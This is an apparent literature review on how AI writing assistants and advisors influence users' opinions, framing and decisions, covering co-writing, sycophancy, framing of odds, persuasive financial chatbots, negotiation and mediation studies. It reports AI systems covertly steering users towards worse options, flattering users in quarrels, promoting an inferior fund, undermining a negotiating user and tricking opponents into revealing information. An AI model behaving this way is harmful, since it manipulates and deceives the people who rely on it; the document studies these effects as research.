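When an official drafts a memo with a model, the model writes some of the sentences. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) started this line of research with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The assistant was set up to argue that social media is good in one group and that it is bad in the other.

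Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the negative assistant had a matching effect in the opposite direction. The difference in expressed opinion was about half a standard deviation.

In a later survey, 45 percent of those who had used the positive assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The positive assistant shifted these answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the negative one by 0.19. So the assistants changed stated opinions, but much of the slant in what people wrote did not appear in their survey answers.

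Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Thirty percent of those who probably disagreed with it said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10 percent of those who probably agreed. Only 14 percent of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, so a demand effect is less likely here than in most of this research.

In early tests, however, the model stopped arguing for its assigned side when a participant argued strongly for the other one. The researchers therefore inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, a kind of reinforcement that a framing habit doesn't get.

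Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, extended this to more political subjects in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The first was about standardised testing in schools. In the second, the assistant had a liberal slant on the death penalty and genetically modified crops, and a conservative slant on fracking and voting rights for people convicted of felonies. Attitudes moved towards the assistant's position on every subject and across political leanings. The shift was roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

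Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others about it afterwards. The lead author explains in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that the researchers had expected both to work because similar measures protect people against misinformation.

This seems to contradict the experiment on misconceptions, in which a cue that the model favoured the opposing party made it 28 percent less persuasive. But people warned about a chatbot they are arguing with can discount its claims as an opponent's, while people warned about autocomplete see only a plausible way to finish their own sentence. A minister's staff might therefore resist a model's briefing more easily than its help with drafting, though nobody has compared the two directly.

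User ratings are no better as a safeguard. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people took advice on everyday problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Some advisors had a hidden aim of steering participants towards a worse option, and preferences for those options rose by up to 20 percentage points in the emotional problems and 38 in the financial ones. Depending on the advisor and the type of problem, 76 to 87 percent of participants still called these advisors helpful.

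### Why the advisor's reasons stick

Plain persuasion is the simplest explanation. The model gives a good argument that the user hadn't thought of, and the user accepts it and later repeats it. This must account for a good part of the results in the Anthropic trial, where the agent's arguments were honest and often sound. It also fits the large persuasion experiments, in which most of the persuasive effect came from facts.

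Persuasion by the AI's arguments doesn't fully explain the writing experiments. In the study on standardised testing, Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave a third group a plain list of AI-written arguments to read instead of the suggestions. If the arguments alone were responsible, the list should have changed people's views about as much as the suggestions did, but it changed them less. People may have skimmed the list, though, and a suggestion in the middle of a sentence is hard to skip. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, the slant also appeared from the first sentence, whereas gradual persuasion would have built up over the post.

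Neuroscience News favours self-persuasion as the explanation. People who put a view into words tend to move towards it, partly because they infer what they think from what they have just said. Psychologists have known this since the 1950s, when Irving Janis and Bert King had students give a talk from a prepared outline while others listened. On two of three topics, the speakers' opinions changed more than the listeners' did. On this account, a suggestion influences users because they adopt it as their own sentence.

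Particle.news reports that opinions shifted even among participants who did not accept the AI's suggested text. This suggests that something besides self-persuasion influenced them. It doesn't rule self-persuasion out, though, because they may have written similar things in their own words.

AI suggestions may influence what people think about even when people reject them. A writer who rejects a suggestion about community spirit has still read it, and is then thinking about community spirit instead of, say, addiction. In the Anthropic trial, the agent usually spoke first, and the researchers said it influenced analysts by "making the case for only one option". In 39 percent of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. They may have had no view for the agent to change, and it gave them one side's considerations to start from.

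Of these explanations, the agenda is closest to framing as Entman described it, because it works through what people leave out. It is also the least tested. Researchers could test it by asking people to list every consideration they can think of, then counting what is missing from the lists of those who had worked with the model.

Saved effort also plays a part. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, the assistant's effect on the fastest writers was nearly twice its effect on those who took four to six minutes. But the slower group still showed a clear effect, and people wrote 63 percent of their sentences without help. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a smaller study of 20 professionals on a data-science task, found that those who delegated more to an agent finished more of the task but produced more invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some speed to check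 the agent's work. However, checking for errors wouldn't catch a one-sided choice between two defensible options, because such a choice isn't an error.

The remedy depends on why people adopt the AI's reasons and words. If they do it to save effort, giving them more time should help. If the model is setting the agenda, it could give the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first, as Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest. Self-persuasion would be the hardest to prevent, since it would occur whenever an official uses a model to draft.

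Asking people whether an advisor influenced them is a poor way to find out. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued properties after seeing listing prices that the researchers had altered. The prices swayed the agents as much as the students, but the students admitted it, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment.

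### Shared words and shared judgment

Words typical of language models have also spread widely outside laboratory studies. Kobak and colleagues (2025) searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for words that suddenly became common after ChatGPT's release, such as "delves". They estimated that language models had helped to write at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts published in 2024. This is mostly evidence that people use models to write, since a model's words can appear in an abstract without the researcher having adopted them.

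Speech provides stronger evidence. Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes, and found an abrupt rise in words that ChatGPT favours, including "delve" and "meticulous". Some of the speakers were probably reading from scripts that a model had polished. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), Anderson, Galpin and Juzek tried to avoid this problem by using unscripted conversations from science and technology podcasts. They still found a moderate increase in such words after 2022, while synonyms that models don't favour showed no consistent change. People therefore seem to pick up a model's vocabulary and use it when speaking without one, although some may have picked it up from other people.

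People can pick up an AI's words without adopting its views. Using the word "delve" doesn't commit anyone to a position, and "stability" suggests only slightly more of one, since it can justify a deployment as easily as a withdrawal. A minister who starts to talk about "managing the situation" after a month with a chatbot may see the river valley differently, or may just think the phrase sounds good in a cabinet paper. Framing can also change what people recommend without changing how they describe a crisis. Gilovich's students recommended a tougher policy after reading small reminders of the Second World War, but they didn't rate the crisis as any more like that war.

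In private quarrels, people sometimes use a model's words without sharing its judgment. Anthropic analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, in which Claude had not been instructed to lean either way. In some, Claude labelled another person's behaviour "toxic" or "manipulative", or wrote a complete message for the user to send to a partner or relative. Some users sent the message and immediately regretted it, making remarks like "it wasn't me".

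The potential for severe distortion of a user's value judgments was rare, appearing in about one conversation in 2,100. Mild potential appeared in about one in 70. The users had generally asked for these verdicts and scripts, so the cases are weak evidence about the effects of framing that users didn't request. But in them a model described a private conflict in adversarial terms, which suggests that stability framing may be confined to international affairs.

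### How to measure uptake of a conflict frame

Self-reports and shared vocabulary are not enough to answer this question, so a researcher has to look at how people describe the problem. In the border crisis, participants would write a few sentences on what is wrong in the valley, what caused it and what would count as solving it. They would then consult a model or, in the control group, read its answers with the habitual framing removed. Later, without the conversation in front of them, they would describe the problem again in a briefing for a colleague who knows nothing about the crisis.

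Judges would label every sentence without knowing who wrote it, which group the writer was in, or whether it came before or after the advice. Jakesch and colleagues' study shows that this is practical. They had 500 judges for 9,223 sentences, and where two judges labelled the same sentence they agreed 84 percent of the time. Part of that is luck, so the researchers also reported Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

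κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their value was 0.76, which implies about 34 percent agreement by chance alone. Opinions on social media are easier to label than frames, so the figure should be lower in a study of conflict. The labels would have to separate deterrence from de-escalation, which the classroom study's stability category did not do. Human judges would also be safer than a model, which might share the advisor's framing habit and apply the coordination problem label too often.

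Suppose the share of sentences with a stability frame rises from 30 to 48 percent among people who used the ordinary model, and from 30 to 36 percent among those who read the edited answers. Uptake is then 12 percentage points, the difference between the two increases. The researcher should also calculate uptake without sentences that copy the model's wording, because people may copy only to save effort.

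Asking participants for a first description may hide some of the model's effect, because people who have put their view in writing may stick to it. For this reason, Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions at the start. One solution is to ask only half the participants, chosen at random, for a first description and check whether the model influences the other half more.

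*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* offers another approach. On each of 300 trials, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased AI's answer and could then change their own. They changed it in about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed. Their first answers are more interesting, since a drift toward the AI's bias there means that people have absorbed it and show it before seeing the AI's answer. A conflict study could give people a series of crises in the same way and compare how they describe the first and the tenth before seeing the AI's advice.

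Studies of whether people adopt an AI's reasons also need to separate those reasons from its recommendations. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) did this with three advisors built around each participant's values. One matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. That study examined which advisor people would choose to consult. To test uptake, a new study could have advisors recommend either talks or reinforcements, and justify each in terms of either stability or rivalry. If people's own descriptions of the situation follow the justification whichever option the advisor recommends, they have taken up the frame.

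Finally, the researcher could test whether participants can reason with the model's framing by adding a new fact, for instance that the eastern army has started to build a road towards the river, and asking what it probably means. Someone who has only borrowed the model's phrases has no particular reason to see the road as anything but preparation for an attack, while a participant who now sees a coordination problem may first ask whether anyone has told the western side what the road is for.

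## Does an AI advisor impose its frame or repeat the user's?

A chatbot that hasn't been told to favor an option mostly supports the plan the user brings to it. A stability habit is therefore less likely to affect people who already have a firm view. Such users don't necessarily become more extreme, because in the broadest test the chatbot's advice moved opposing choices slightly closer together. Chatbots told to promote one option can have much larger effects, but researchers have mostly tested them on other kinds of decisions, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

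### Two ministers and one chatbot

An AI advisor's framing habit can only affect a user if it persists after the user has described the problem in their own terms. A sycophantic model could adopt the user's framing instead. A hawkish minister and a dovish one would then each get an analysis in their own terms, and neither would see how the model describes the valley when the prompt doesn't suggest a framing.

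Yarhi-Milo warns that heads of government face "a real risk that AI will amplify leaders' own biases". The trade publication TechTarget raises a similar concern about chief executives, warning that an agreeable chatbot can turn an executive's first preference into a polished recommendation with the inconsistencies removed.

The two hypotheses predict different results. Suppose ministers rate their support for sending troops from 0 to 100 before and after consulting a model. The hawks start at 70 and the doves at 30. The figures below are invented to show the patterns.

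| What the advisor does | Hawks afterwards | Doves afterwards | Shared shift | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthens each user's own view | 75 | 25 | 0 | +10 |
| Applies the same stability frame to everyone | 62 | 22 | −8 | 0 |
| Adds considerations each user had missed | 65 | 35 | 0 | −10 |

The shared shift is the average of the two groups' changes, and the change in the gap is the hawks' change minus the doves' change. An advisor that only repeated the user's view, without making it more convincing, would leave both numbers at zero. The second row assumes that stability framing makes people less willing to send troops, though the same vocabulary can also justify a deployment.

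### The £97 donation

Maier and colleagues tested an AI advisor that was not told to take a side. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. The experimenters promised to carry out the winner's choice. Some participants first discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided alone. About 150 of the 572 participants served as the human advisors.

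People who had talked to the model gave £25.8 on average, compared with £28.3 for those who had talked to a person and £30.4 for those who had no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the study doesn't rule out an effect. The results are compatible with anything from the model lowering donations by about £10 to raising them by about £1. A Bayesian analysis found the results 2.4 times as likely if the model made no difference as if it made one, which is only weak evidence that it made none.

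The design may also have hidden some of the effect. Both groups with advisors stated a provisional donation amount before the chat, while the group without advice made only a final decision. The provisional amount accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in final donations, and some people may have stuck to it because they had already written it down.

The model affirmed the user's plan, openly or by building on it, in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisors. But the human advisors weren't much more critical. Only 3 percent of them challenged the user outright, and the model never did. About half of the human advisors neither affirmed the plan nor challenged the user. They wrote 65 words per conversation on average, compared with the model's 525, so much of the difference in affirmation may come from people who put little effort into advising.

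When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision to the model directly, without a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. It did this whether they cast it as a participant or as an advisor. In live conversations, however, it suggested an average of £36.7, close to the human advisors' average of £35.9.

When asked alone, the model gave £66.6 more than the £30.4 that people gave without advice. In conversation, it suggested an average of only £6.3 more than these people gave, about 9 percent of the original difference. Even this £6.3 may not reflect the model's own generosity, because the human advisors suggested almost the same amount as the model.

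Maier and colleagues conclude that the model came to resemble its users by accommodating their perspective. The model may instead suggest about a third to anyone it talks with whose own money is at stake, whatever that person wants. Comparing each suggestion with the user's provisional amount would help separate these explanations.

Either way, a model's answers in isolation can be a poor guide to its advice. Someone who saw a model give the same answer 20 times out of 20 on a benchmark would infer an extremely strong habit and expect the model to tell people to give everything away. The evidence for stability framing comes from the same kind of test, since the simulations gave models a briefing but no user with an opinion. It shows how models describe a crisis when no user has offered a view, but a minister with a plan may get quite different advice.

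However, the donation study doesn't rule out that models have habitual ways of framing a choice, because nobody counted the frames in its conversations. A model could agree to a smaller donation while still describing the choice in terms of lives saved.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Personal quarrels are closer to conflict than donations are, and sycophancy does more obvious harm there. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advice-givers. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in 39 percent of cases, and the models' average rate was 48 percent higher. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51 percent of these posts,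 although all had been chosen because the community had ruled against the writer.

The study's headline figure is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This seems to be a difference in percentage points, since one of the human baselines was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

Maier and colleagues object that the human answers came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people are expected to argue. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum may reflect the norms of a particular population, but they report that the result held against other baselines, including the judgments of paid online workers. The donation study, which didn't use Reddit, also found that the model affirmed users more than people did. So models probably affirm users more than people do, though the size of the difference depends on which people the researchers choose and how hard those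 people try.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose model took their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. In the two experiments with imagined conflicts, this willingness was 21 and 28 percent lower.

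One possible reason is that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, and leaving it out helped frame the quarrel. In the border crisis, equivalent advice to the western government would not mention how the eastern army had understood the warning shots.

The experiments can't show how much of the effect came from the sycophantic model, because they compared it only with a model instructed to disapprove of users. The researchers didn't include a neutral model, partly because participants often read neutral replies as agreement, and they had no group without advice. The disapproving model may have talked people into apologising, in which case the sycophantic one could have had little effect. The sycophantic model was also following instructions, but it endorsed users about as often as commercial systems do, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a default chatbot.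 The disapproving model is less realistic, since few people consult a chatbot instructed to disapprove of them.

### Agreement without extremism

Schwardmann and John Conlon provide the missing comparison with no advice. Their study used 30 decisions, including a prisoner's dilemma and a choice about how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others first talked for a few minutes with a chatbot set up to resemble ordinary consumer products. The suggested opening message to the chatbot included their leaning.

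In the average conversation, 62 percent of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, people who leaned one way ended up 0.11 standard deviations closer to the other side than similar people who had decided alone, and people who leaned the other way ended up 0.10 closer. These shifts closed about a fifth of the gap between the two groups (last row of the table above). Most experts (82 percent of 249) had predicted that the chatbot would push people apart.

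A likely reason is that the 38 percent of considerations that didn't support the user's leaning had more influence. People usually know the case for what they already want to do, so an argument against it tells them more. When Schwardmann and Conlon told the chatbot to help users feel confident in their leaning, the supporting share rose to 77 percent and the gap no longer shrank, though it didn't grow either. The balance of arguments predicted the effect on choices better than agreement or flattery did.

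The effect may be smaller than the main estimate. Three of the decisions, including the prisoner's dilemma, had only two options. With two options, random changes of mind can make two groups' choices more alike without any learning. When the researchers used participants' certainty instead of their choices for these three decisions, the overall effect fell from about 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations.

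The pooled result also can't show whether the chatbot had a framing habit. The same direction meant giving more money in one decision and saving more in another, so a consistent push in each decision could cancel out in the average. Calculating the shared shift separately for each decision would show whether the chatbot had such habits.

The evidence on confidence supports Yarhi-Milo's fear more than the evidence on choices does. Talking to the ordinary chatbot made people 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more certain that they had chosen well. Schwardmann and Conlon interpret this as learning, and people did become more accurate on questions with a right answer. But the more sycophantic version raised certainty further while reducing errors by less, so at least some of the extra confidence probably came from the chatbot agreeing with them. The donation study, by contrast, found no significant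 difference in confidence.

Agreement is only informative if the advisor would have disagreed with a bad plan. Suppose that a minister is 60 percent sure of a plan and thinks an independent adviser would endorse it 80 percent of the time if it were good and 40 percent if it were bad. An endorsement should then raise the minister's confidence to 75 percent:

0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.75

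If the adviser endorses 87 percent of plans whether they are good or bad, an endorsement should leave the minister's confidence at 60 percent. A leader who mistakes a sycophantic model for an independent adviser will therefore become too confident in an unchanged plan. Cheng and colleagues found signs of this mistake. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", and in one experiment the replies had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

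It isn't clear whether people would choose such an advisor. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants were 13 percent more likely to want to return to the sycophantic model than to one that disapproved of them. But in Schwardmann and Conlon's experiment, extra sycophancy made the conversation less useful and less enjoyable than one with an ordinary chatbot, so users may want about as much agreement as they already get.

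Over time, a sycophantic model might also make its users less patient with colleagues who offer a different frame. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, one of them three weeks long, with 3,075 people.

### The same odds in different words

A user can influence a model's advice without wanting a particular answer. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested equivalence framing on seven models. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal claims, and asked the models whether the person should go ahead. One version of each scenario gave the chance of success, such as 60 percent, and another gave the matching chance of failure, 40 percent.

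The models could answer yes, no or uncertain. Rewording the question changed their answer in 32.4 percent of cases, ranging from 22 percent for Qwen3-VL to 63 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Randomness explains little of this. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeating an identical question changed the answer 7 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when the frame changed.

The models switched between "yes" and "no" in just 0.63 percent of cases, and 98 percent of the changes were to or from "uncertain". Most often, a model that answered "uncertain" for a chance of success answered "no" for the equivalent chance of failure. The next most common change was from "yes" to "uncertain". These two account for 92 percent of the changes, so when the wording changed the advice, describing the odds as a chance of failure nearly always made it more negative.

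In the border crisis, this kind of sensitivity wouldn't consistently favour hawks or doves. A minister who asks about a counterattack with a 40 percent chance of failure would probably get more cautious advice than one who asks about the same counterattack with a 60 percent chance of success. But a minister who describes peace talks by their chance of failure would get less encouragement to negotiate. None of the scenarios involved conflict, so the effect could be larger or smaller in one that did.

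Stating both probabilities is a simple remedy for the framing of odds. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the frame changed the models' answers in only 6.7 percent of cases, about as often as answers changed when an identical question was asked twice. When they instead told the models to look past the wording, the rate was 23 percent. Emphasis framing, such as calling a crisis "a test of resolve," is harder to correct this way because the phrase has no exact complement that a program could add. The user would have to supply a rival account of the crisis.

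### A chatbot with a fund to promote

Instructed chatbots can be far more influential. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked participants to set up a savings plan and choose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index. Each provider charged a fee on every purchase and took a percentage of the final value. If x is the amount paid in each period, b the purchase fee and a the final percentage, then:

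final value = (x − b) × (1 − a) × growth

Growth is the same for both providers, so for almost any amount one of them is better however the market performs, but it is hard to tell which. Suppose provider A charges £2 per purchase and 4 percent at the end, while B charges £4 and 2 percent. Before growth, someone who invests £50 at a time keeps £46.08 with A and £45.08 with B, while someone who invests £200 keeps £190.08 with A and £192.08 with B. The two providers are equal at £100 per purchase.

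A GPT-5 mini chatbot had instructions to promote one provider, picked at random. The share of people choosing correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher than among people without advice when the chatbot promoted the better provider, and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. Promoting the better provider rather than the worse one therefore raised the share by about 53 points.

Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their decision didn't reduce its influence. Human advisors who earned a commission for selling one provider also influenced people's choices, but the bank-labeled chatbot's effect was larger by 9.9 points when promoting the better provider and by 13.6 points when promoting the worse one.

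Greubel and colleagues call one of their chatbots "neutral" only because it had no bank label. It too had instructions to promote a provider, so the experiment doesn't show what an ordinary chatbot would have advised.

### Does the instruction explain the difference?

One explanation for the contrast with the donation study is that an instruction gives the model a position to push, which the user's opinion can't easily change, while a model without an instruction adapts to the user. The donation study supports the claim about uninstructed models, since the model's apparent preference for charity mostly disappeared once it was in a conversation.

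But the two experiments also differ in the type of decision. Choosing a provider has a right answer that most people can't work out, so they have good reason to rely on an advisor who seems able to. There is no right answer about how to donate, and people know their own wishes better than any advisor does. Similarly, human advisors without an assigned position had no detectable effect on donations, while those on commission changed investment choices. Either the advisor's aim or the type of decision could explain these differences.

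Studies that keep the decision the same are more informative, and they suggest that instructions matter. In Schwardmann and Conlon's experiment, one added instruction removed the chatbot's tendency to bring people together. Schwardmann and Conlon also report that Rathje and colleagues (2025) found no effect of standard models on attitudes to four divisive political issues, though models instructed to agree or disagree sometimes shifted those attitudes. One of the issues was gun control, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

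These comparisons don't show that instructions are the whole explanation. Schwardmann and Conlon's ordinary chatbot had similar effects on decisions with and without a right answer, which is slight evidence that the type of decision doesn't explain the difference. However, they measured whether the chatbot made people's decisions more alike. A chatbot that promotes one option might still sway people who are confused more easily than people who know what they want. A good test would include both kinds of decision and assign people to an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to promote an option, or no advice.

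It may also matter whether the user has a view before asking, because a model can't be sycophantic without a view to agree with. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, even the supposedly neutral model moved Democrats and Republicans in the same direction on obscure policies. A framing habit in the model would have that effect, but the facts alone might also explain it. In the Anthropic trial, the agent usually spoke first and the analysts mostly followed it, but it had instructions to favour one option.

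A crisis raises both kinds of question. Whether the eastern army is preparing an attack is a question of fact, though the minister doesn't know the answer, while how much risk to accept is a question of values. On this evidence, a model's stability habit is most likely to influence a minister who asks an open question about the battalions before forming an opinion, and least likely to influence one who already has a plan and asks for help with it.

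Sycophancy and a framing habit could also appear in the same answer. For example, a hawkish minister might propose reinforcing the guard posts, and the model might agree and say that reinforcements would stabilise the border. The minister's plan hasn't changed, but the reasons for it now sound calmer. An experiment that only measured support for sending troops would find no effect. To detect this, researchers would have to give hawks and doves the same uninstructed model and count both the frames it used and the actions it endorsed in its replies to each group.

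## What happens when AI helps people negotiate, settle disputes or deliberate on policy?

AI help makes disputes calmer more reliably than it makes people agree. An AI adviser barely changed what people earned in a bargaining game, and a live AI mediator reduced negative emotion without significantly reducing the number of failed talks. The strongest results come from policy discussions, where people's views moved closer together after they read AI-written group statements, which they often said expressed their view better than their own words did. But the mediators and the discussion system were instructed or trained to seek agreement, so these results are better evidence of the effects of a deliberate push towards common ground than of a framing habit.

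### Bargaining with an AI adviser

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, so a good trade left both sides better off, but nobody knew the others' values. On each turn, one player offered a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined.

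Every group played three nine-turn games, each with a different kind of optional help from the same Gemini model. The Advisor suggested a move, the Coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and the Delegate made the move for the player. The researchers measured joint gains as a share of the most the group could have earned. In an earlier study, groups without AI reached 53.7 percent.

| Help available | Change in joint gains, in percentage points | p-value after correction | Players who would choose it again |
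|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.6 | 1.00 | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 | 1.00 | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 | 0.10 | 19% |

Zhu and colleagues write in their summary that the Delegate significantly increased joint gains, but the increase isn't statistically significant once they correct for testing three kinds of help. The estimate may also be too high. It implies that groups with a Delegate reached about 62 percent, while simulated groups made up entirely of AI players reached 59.5 percent. It would be a little odd for people who used the AI only some of the time to do better than the AI on its own.

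Any benefit from the Delegate came from better swaps, not noticeably more agreements. Groups accepted about 44 percent of offers with the Advisor, 51 percent with the Coach and 48 percent with the Delegate. The benefit seems to have spread to the other players, since even the swaps people proposed without AI created more joint value in Delegate games than similar swaps did in Advisor games.

The Advisor's suggestions were good, but players often changed or ignored them. People on their own tend to make cautious trades, such as one chip for one chip, which look fair but leave a lot of value unclaimed. Advised players drifted back to these trades. Time pressure probably contributed, since the model took about 10 of the 60 seconds in each turn, but players mostly kept their own idea of a fair trade. A Delegate's habits shape the offer directly, because no player has to accept its advice first.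 A government that lets a model draft and send routine proposals would therefore be more exposed to the model's habits than one that only asks for suggestions.

### Does cooperative coaching cost the user anything?

Joint gains can rise while the coached person does worse. Suppose two sides would normally split 100 points equally. A coach teaches one side to be open and friendly, which raises the total to 120 but lowers the coached side's share to 40 percent. The coached side gets 48 points instead of 50, and the other side gets 72.

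To test whether this happens, researchers would have to coach some negotiators to be cooperative and then have them face a hard bargainer. The closest design is an experiment by Harang Ju of MIT, in which pairs of people negotiate while an AI suggests messages that are warm, dominant or merely fluent, and a control group gets no AI. The Program on Negotiation's *PON AI Summit* describes the experiment but gives no results. The same page reports that ACE, a coach built from transcripts of MBA students' negotiations, improved people's performance in a second negotiation by pointing out their mistakes in the first, but ACE doesn't promote a cooperative style.

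Other coaching studies provide even less evidence about the downside. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and Parekh, 2025) compared a purpose-built coach, ChatGPT and an ordinary handbook among 267 people. It studied how prepared people were, not the deals they made. In interviews, participants said they liked rehearsing with the AI but found its guidance wordy and fragmented, while the handbook gave them confidence. In a master's thesis with 43 participants, Voo (2026) found that an AI assistant instructed to undermine its user made negotiations less successful, and that users consistently failed to notice. The sample was very small, and the assistant's behavior was extreme and came from its instructions.

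Evidence from human negotiators suggests that being friendly can lead to a worse deal. In *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive*, Jeong, Minson and colleagues studied bargaining over a fixed amount, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Offers in tough, firm language drew better counteroffers than warm ones. Recipients enjoyed both equally, although most people expect warmth to be better liked and to get better deals. Harvard revoked the tenure of one co-author, Francesca Gino, in 2025 after investigating allegations, which she denies, that she falsified data in other papers. An independent replication would therefore be useful.

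If the result holds, a negotiator whose AI softens every message could lose money without realising why. Warmth may work better when there are several issues to trade, because it encourages people to reveal what they care about. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition between AI negotiators that fits this idea. Warmer agents had better outcomes overall, but dominant ones claimed more of the value. According to MIT Sloan, the competition included more than 180,000 negotiations, and one of the agents best at claiming value tried to trick its opponents into revealing private information. A person would probably notice such a request, but an AI agent trained to follow instructions might comply.

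### Why bystanders' preferences are weak evidence

A mediator hears both sides, unlike the sycophantic adviser in a private quarrel, and reframes the dispute as part of the job. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues describe disputes as arguments about a past wrong, which people can settle only if they start looking ahead to a possible deal.

In an invented dispute over a basketball jersey, the buyer says the seller sent the wrong one, the seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. The two sides have to settle the refund, both reviews and any apologies. GPT-4 read 1,782 transcripts of this dispute and rated the need for a mediator in each from 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 5.5 for disputes that ended in failure and 3.2 for those that ended in agreement, so it could recognise trouble, at least in transcripts.

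In the next part of the study, novices recruited online read recorded disputes and wrote a message wherever they would have stepped in. The researchers chose 20 disputes in which both the novice and the model had intervened. They asked 106 other people to each compare the two interventions from one dispute without knowing which was which. Seventy-one preferred the model's and 35 preferred the novice's.

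This doesn't tell us much about what would have helped the buyer and seller, who never received either message. The observers judged whether a suggestion sounded sensible without seeing its consequences. They also had nothing at stake and weren't angry with anyone. Someone who feels cheated may be irritated by a polished sentence about finding a fair solution, even if it impresses a bystander.

In Hale and colleagues' second study, human novices acted as mediators in 98 live disputes and rated their own help more highly than the buyers and sellers did. The two sides reached agreement in 81 percent of disputes where the mediator stepped in and 77 percent of those where the mediator stayed silent, which is not a significant difference.

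Afterwards, GPT-4o read the same disputes and marked where it would have stepped in. In the half of the disputes where the novice's timing was closest to the model's, 11 percent ended in failure, compared with 29 percent in the other half. The trend fell just short of significance (p = 0.08), but participants also felt better about the outcome and the relationship when the timing was similar.

Part of this pattern could come from how the researchers measured similarity. If the novice steps in after message 3 and the model after message 5, the distance between them is 2. But if the model steps in after message 4 of a 12-message dispute and the novice never does, every message from the fourth to the last counts as a mismatch, so the distance is 9. The novice and the model will therefore tend to look similar in short, friendly disputes, whatever the mediator's skill, and those disputes are also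 likely to end well.

Another measure, which compared the reasons for stepping in, largely avoids this problem. Novices whose reasons matched the model's had significantly fewer failures. But a simple misunderstanding may be easier to recognise and fix than a deadlock, so the result doesn't prove that imitating the model would help.

### A live AI mediator

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested an AI mediator in live disputes about the same jersey. They had 164 people play the seller and GPT-4o play the buyer. Some disputes had a mediator built on GPT-5, some had a human novice mediator, and some had no mediator. They instructed the AI mediator to stay neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement.

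| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| Nobody | 59 | 54% |
| Human novice | 50 | 58% |

These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). They could still be real, because reliably detecting a gap as large as the one between the AI and the novices would take about 340 disputes per group.

The effect on tone was clearer. Another model scored the emotions in each of the seller's messages, with the scores adding up to 1. Negative emotion fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 afterwards, and positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Neither changed significantly with the human mediators, or at the points in unmediated disputes where the AI would have stepped in. The scores agreed moderately with human ratings of anger and compassion but not at all with ratings of fear, so the drop in negative emotion probably reflects a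 drop in anger.

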